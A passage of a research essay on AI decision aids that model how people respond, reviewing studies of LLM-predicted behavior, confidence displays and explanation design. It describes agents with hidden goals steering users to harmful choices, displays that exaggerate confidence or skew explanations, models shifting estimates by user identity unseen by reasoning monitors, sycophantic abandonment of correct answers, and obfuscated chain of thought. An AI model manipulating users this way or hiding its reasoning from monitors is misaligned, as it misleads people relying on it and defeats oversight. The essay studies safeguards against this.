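Predicting what people will do is harder than predicting what they will say. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared predictions from three small language models with the results of an experiment on climate messages involving 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points on average, while simple regressions fitted to the experiment's data were off by about 4. Reversing a message's persuasive content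 generally moved the models' predictions about beliefs in the expected direction, but their predictions about behavior showed no consistent pattern.

Language models have been poor at predicting how often people rely on an AI. Wang and Hu asked open models to play the participants in the experiment on certain and uncertain wording. The best model's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 points on average. One small model never relied on the AI, and another relied on it in most cases even when the wording was weak. Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording almost correctly but was off by 30.9 points on average, so it evidently predicted which wording was more convincing better than how often people would rely on it. The best current models are much more capable than these and might do better.

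### Whether psychological tactics help

If a language model already knows how to influence people, explaining psychological tactics to it should add little. Sabour and colleagues compared a neutral agent that tried to help the participant, a manipulative agent with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third agent with the same hidden goal plus a set of established tactics such as guilt and false urgency.

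| Decision | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The figures show how often people switched to a harmful option. For decisions about money, the paper's abstract gives slightly different figures of 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only the hidden goal. The hidden goal had a large effect on these rates, but the tactics had no significant effect. For decisions about money, 28.9% of people who met the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who met the agent with only the hidden goal.

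Akbulut and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. In the policy conversations, telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics raised the share of its responses that contained them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but didn't significantly increase the changes in people's beliefs and actions. In the conversations about investments and supplements, the instruction increased some of the effects.

These results could come from a language model that could already choose tactics that work, but an agent that simply recommended the harmful option might get much the same result, because people often accept recommendations. The tactics might also be ineffective whichever agent uses them. Neither study included an agent that made the harmful recommendation without adapting its arguments.

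### Whether the reward creates this knowledge or directs it

An aid built on a language model may therefore learn less about people from a team-accuracy reward than is assumed in the argument. The reward might mainly teach the aid to use what it has already learned when selecting what to show.

HD-RL provides some evidence for this. Its simulator used features that Qwen already had, and only the small networks learned from people's decisions. But Qwen's imitations of the volunteers were a poor substitute for those decisions, so the researchers still needed records of what people actually decided to find out which of Qwen's features mattered to them on this task.

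Kolluri, Wu and colleagues show in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* that such records can also improve predictions beyond the tasks they come from. Training on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments brought their best model's predictions 36% closer to people's responses in studies left out of the training data. A reward based on the decisions of many users in many settings might have a similar effect, but one based on a single task would provide much less variety.

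Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much more persuasive a language model becomes when it uses a response model. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.32 points of persuasion for open models with only basic training in conversation, but 0.63 points for commercial models that their developers had trained extensively.

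We would expect a smaller gain if the commercial models had already learned most of what the response model had. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the commercial models' replies were more alike, so the response model had less variety to choose from. They could test this by having the response model choose from equally varied sets of replies.

For decision aids, the most informative experiment would measure what a language model can predict about people before and after training for team accuracy. Researchers could ask the model how often people will follow various pieces of advice on several tasks, train it on one of those tasks, and then ask again. They could repeat this with a copy trained only for its own accuracy to see how much of any change came from the team reward.

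| Result of training for team accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Better displays, but no better predictions | The aid learned habits, or learned to use what it already knew |
| Better predictions only on the trained task | The reward taught it something specific to the task |
| Better predictions on the other tasks too | The reward improved a general model of people |

The first result could mean either that training gave the aid new knowledge about people or that the aid already had it, because a language model may have knowledge that it doesn't use when answering direct questions. Researchers could test this as Shu and colleagues did, by fitting small networks to the aid's internal activity before and after training. If the networks predicted people's decisions equally well both times, the knowledge was probably there from the start. Researchers could also use the same reward to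 train an aid that had no pretraining. If that aid became better at predicting people on unfamiliar tasks, it would show that the reward can create general knowledge about people by itself.

If most of an aid's knowledge of how people respond came from pretraining, designers couldn't avoid it by choosing a different reward. An aid trained only for its own accuracy would have much the same model of people as one trained for team accuracy, but less practice using that model to choose what to show them.

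## Confining the response model to the display layer

Designers may not be able to stop an AI from learning about people, but they can try to control which part of the system uses what it learns. One reply to the argument is that this control is enough. The AI estimates the answer honestly, and a separate display layer decides how to show the estimate. Only the display layer, or the process that trained it, has information about how people respond. For example, a program that reads X-rays might output 80% without any data about doctors, and the display layer might raise this to 95% because doctors underuse the program's advice. The X-ray program couldn't use the response model to deceive anyone, however good the model was.

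Confining the response model to the display layer would keep it out of the AI's own reasoning. That might not protect the doctor, though, because the doctor sees only what the display layer shows.

### Where the information about people sits

The 2022 confidence display comes closest to the ideal. Vodrahalli and colleagues needed only the AI's output, so their training never changed the AI itself. They used a response model to choose α and β, but the finished display runs without it, so they could train the response model on people's age and sex, which a deployed aid might not have. The display keeps only those two numbers, which many different response models could produce. A large β might mean that people ignore weak advice, or just that the advice is good enough for exaggeration to help. Anyone who knows the rule can also easily reverse the curve. With α = 1 and β = 1, a displayed 95%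 stands for an estimate of 87%.

A live component instead keeps its response model and uses it for every case. Shu and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Yosuke Fukuchi and Seiji Yamada that predicts what a user would decide after seeing various combinations of explanations. It then shows the combination predicted to bring the user's decision closest to the AI's recommendation, whether or not that recommendation is right. The altered explanations in Li and Yin's experiment also depended on a response model in this way.

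A language model trained against a simulated reader is harder to separate into parts. Designers can delete the simulated reader, but what HD-RL's hint writer learned in training stays in its weights. Shu and colleagues left Qwen's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, a common technique called low-rank adaptation. Removing the additional weights would restore the original model, but it wouldn't remove what Qwen had already learned about people from text. The hint writer also has no separate display layer. It infers who probably wrote the post and words the hints accordingly, without outputting an estimate that someone could compare with the hints.

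| | Fixed curve | Live component | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about people that remains in use | Two numbers | A whole response model, and perhaps records of each user | Whatever training added to the weights, plus what the model learned from text |
| Messages it can send | One number, the same for every case with the same estimate | Whatever the screen allows, such as a score for each feature | Any text, unless something enforces a format |
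| Whether the AI's other behavior can draw on it | No | Only if the AI can query the component or read its records | Yes, if the same weights do other jobs |
| Who could copy or retarget it | The curve is of little use elsewhere, but anyone with the decision data could fit a new one | Anyone who controls the component can change its target | Anyone with the weights can train them further |

### What a narrow channel can prevent

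The harm a display layer can do depends partly on what it is able to show. The person in the odds example starts at 40% for A and multiplies their own odds by the square root of the displayed odds, while the AI's own estimate for A is 80%. Without restrictions, a display could lead this person to any belief. If the display has to keep the AI's recommended answer, as the 2022 curve does, the lowest figure it can show for A is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. That figure leaves the person at 40%, so no permitted display can push them lower.

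But a person who thinks A is 40% likely chooses B, even though the combined evidence makes A 73% likely. Hiding the AI's confidence is enough to cause this mistake, so a designer might want a stricter rule.

| Rule for the display | Figures it can show for A | Person's final chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Anything | Anything |
| Keep the recommended answer | 50% or more | 40% or more |
| Never understate the AI's estimate | 80% or more | 57% or more |
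| Stay within 10 points of the AI's estimate | 70% to 90% | 50.5% to 67% |

A display that never understates the estimate can't stop this person from choosing A. But it can still exaggerate without limit, which does harm when the AI is wrong. The 10-point rule limits distortion in both directions, but it also forbids 94%, the most helpful figure for this person. Someone who started at 25% would need a display above 90% to choose A, so under this rule the aid couldn't help them.

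The display layer's inputs also limit how it can be misused. The 2022 curve receives only the AI's confidence, so it has to show the same figure for a man and a woman with the same estimate. Someone who controlled the curve could make everybody rely on the AI too much or too little, but couldn't push decisions in opposite directions for men and women, as Li and Yin's harmful explanations did.

The reply is largely right for a fixed curve with limits like these. The AI can't use the curve to deceive people, and an auditor could make a one-page plot of every figure the AI might show.

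### Misleading people without touching the AI

Explanations give a display layer much more freedom. In Li and Yin's income task, each explanation had scores for seven facts about a person. If each score could take only ten values, there would be ten million possible explanations. Requiring the scores' total to support the AI's recommendation would rule out only about half.

Li and Yin's program used this freedom to make people's decisions less fair on most tasks, without changing the AI's recommendations or having access to the AI. This complete separation protected the AI's reasoning, but not the people who relied on its recommendations.

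A manipulator may not need a response model. Li and Yin cite a 2020 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, in which handmade changes to explanations, such as hiding sensitive features, misled people about whether to trust an AI. Protecting users therefore requires controlling the messages as well as the response model. For explanations like these, a designer could store the standard method's scores so that an auditor could compare them with the scores on the screen.

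A format can also restrict output less than it appears to. HD-RL's instructions require every hint to follow a "Look for" template. A program could easily check that a hint fits the template, but a hint can fit whether it implies the right author or the wrong one.

### Records that outlast the aid

Deleting a response model achieves little if someone keeps the decision data used to train it. Vodrahalli and colleagues published their decision data on GitHub, and Shu and colleagues released theirs along with the trained hint writer. These releases let other researchers check and extend the work, but they also let anyone fit a new response model and use it for a different goal. For this reason, Li and Yin stress "the critical importance of securing human-AI interaction data" in their discussion of ethics.

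Security would help more where the data is harder to replace. Li and Yin trained each response model on only 630 to 1,200 decisions, from participants who earned at most $2.20 each. Someone could collect a similar set by paying participants less than $200 in total per task. HD-RL's data would be harder to replace because collecting it took four months and 2,452 volunteers. An outsider might be unable to collect records of particular experts, such as the radiologists at one hospital, and those records would be the most useful for misleading those experts.

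Ordinary use creates the same kind of data. A hospital that logs each X-ray, the advice on the screen and the doctor's decision has what it needs to train a response model, even if the designers trained the aid only for its own accuracy. The hospital may need these logs to investigate mistakes, so it can't simply delete them. It could restrict access and remove the doctors' names. That would make it harder to target one doctor, but the logs would still show how the doctors respond as a group.

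### Whether the AI's estimate is independent of the user

The reply also assumes that the AI's estimate doesn't depend on the user. Designers can guarantee this for a program that receives only an X-ray, but a language model that talks with the user may adjust its estimate to suit them.

In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same questions under 280 user identities. When the user was a well-known figure in AI, Claude Sonnet 5 put its chance of solving hard problems 1.5 points lower, on average, than it did for members of the general public. That shift is small, but an honest estimate shouldn't depend on who is asking. Across the main experiments, the models' reasoning explicitly mentioned recognizing the user in fewer than 1% of trials, so someone monitoring the reasoning would probably miss the effect.

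A user's reaction can also change the answer itself. *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models abandon a correct answer when the user questions it. A version of Google's Gemma 2 trained for conversation did so 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the version without that training. Strengthening an internal feature linked to addressing someone raised the conversational version's rate from 75% to 85%, while strengthening an opposing feature lowered it to 74%. Strengthening such features didn't have the same effect in models without conversational training.

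Sun and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which the user was always labeled "John". The model was about as deferential to users whose names weren't in this training as it was to John. Hiding the user's identity might therefore prevent the shift that Zhong and colleagues found, but it wouldn't stop a model from deferring to whoever is using it. A designer could reduce both problems by recording the model's estimate before it receives any information about the user or the user's opinion. The display layer would then start from an estimate that the conversation couldn't have changed.

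### Finding and removing what a model infers about its user

If one language model does both the estimating and the talking, designers may want to check what it has inferred about the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), an early attempt, reports finding approximate representations of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status inside a version of Llama 2. It also describes a screen that let users see and change them. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that researchers can read gender, race and class from models' internal activity with high precision. A more recent method, described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, translates the internal activity of Claude models into written descriptions, which can mention traits such as the user's gender.

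Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, explain why ordinary training on human approval would encourage such inferences. A model that knows more about the person judging its answers can adapt to that person's needs, but it can also exploit gaps in their knowledge. The researchers trained a program to answer questions about a model's internal activity. On real conversations, the program identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. They suggest using such programs to show users what a model has inferred about them, and to block personalization based on traits users didn't mean to disclose.

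A description of the user isn't enough for a response model, because an aid can't predict from someone's age and gender whether they will follow advice displayed at 80%. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, came closer by including the user's trust in AI and tolerance for its errors among 13 traits. They compressed the beliefs that each of three small language models held about its user into 128 numbers, which they could read and edit. In Llama 3.1, their edits changed the model's belief about the chosen trait 78% of the time, but also changed its beliefs about other traits 37% of the time.

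In all three models, the internal direction for a trusting user was nearly the same as the directions for tolerant, friendly and well-meaning users. This looks more like a general impression of how pleasant users are than a detailed model of how credulous they are. The overlap might also reflect the data, since more than half of the conversations came from a collection of adversarial prompts, in which these traits may have varied together.

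In the same experiments, programs trained to detect traits from artificial cues in the prompt scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar prompts, but at most 0.43 on natural conversations. An audit that relied on invented users could therefore miss much of what a model infers about real ones.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tried to remove the influence of such inferences. They asked language models to recommend movies after conversations containing indirect cues to the user's race, gender or age. They then subtracted the internal signal associated with one kind of cue. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting it at five times the strength of exact removal changed the recommendations 2.5 to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did. This lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge by at most 2.8 points.

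Removing one influence without disturbing another was harder. In conversations with two kinds of cue, seven of 18 attempts significantly reduced recommendations associated with the targeted trait, and only three of those seven left the other trait's recommendations unchanged. Removal can also discard useful behavior, such as a model's tendency to suggest suitable movies to children.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the information was gone or the models had only stopped showing it. Holmov and colleagues raise a similar concern about stopping a model from stating its judgments of the user. The judgments may still affect its behavior, and they become harder to inspect.

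### Whether training the display changes the rest of the model

Nobody has tested whether HD-RL's training affected how Qwen behaves on other tasks. Other kinds of narrow training have effects outside their subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models further trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. Comparing each model's internal activity with the original model's revealed the subject of the training, even when both models read only the first few words of unrelated web pages. An AI investigator given these comparisons was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only question the models.

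Similar traces in a hint writer would mean that its training had affected more than its hints. They wouldn't show that it could predict people's responses on other tasks, because a model can carry traces of a subject into other tasks without being able to use what it learned about that subject in them. The traces might help an auditor discover that a developer had trained a model on people's reactions. But mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed such traces, so their absence would be only weak evidence that the developer hadn't done this.

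Using separate models can reduce this kind of leakage. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training only a language model's final output can also change the reasoning it writes beforehand. The researchers' summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, proposes using different models for the reasoning and the output, so that training one doesn't change the other's weights. A decision aid could likewise use one model to estimate the answer and another to present it. The designers would also have to avoid training the estimator on the reward for people's decisions. Otherwise, for the person in the odds example, the estimator could get more reward by reporting 94% itself, and the system would no longer contain an honest estimate.
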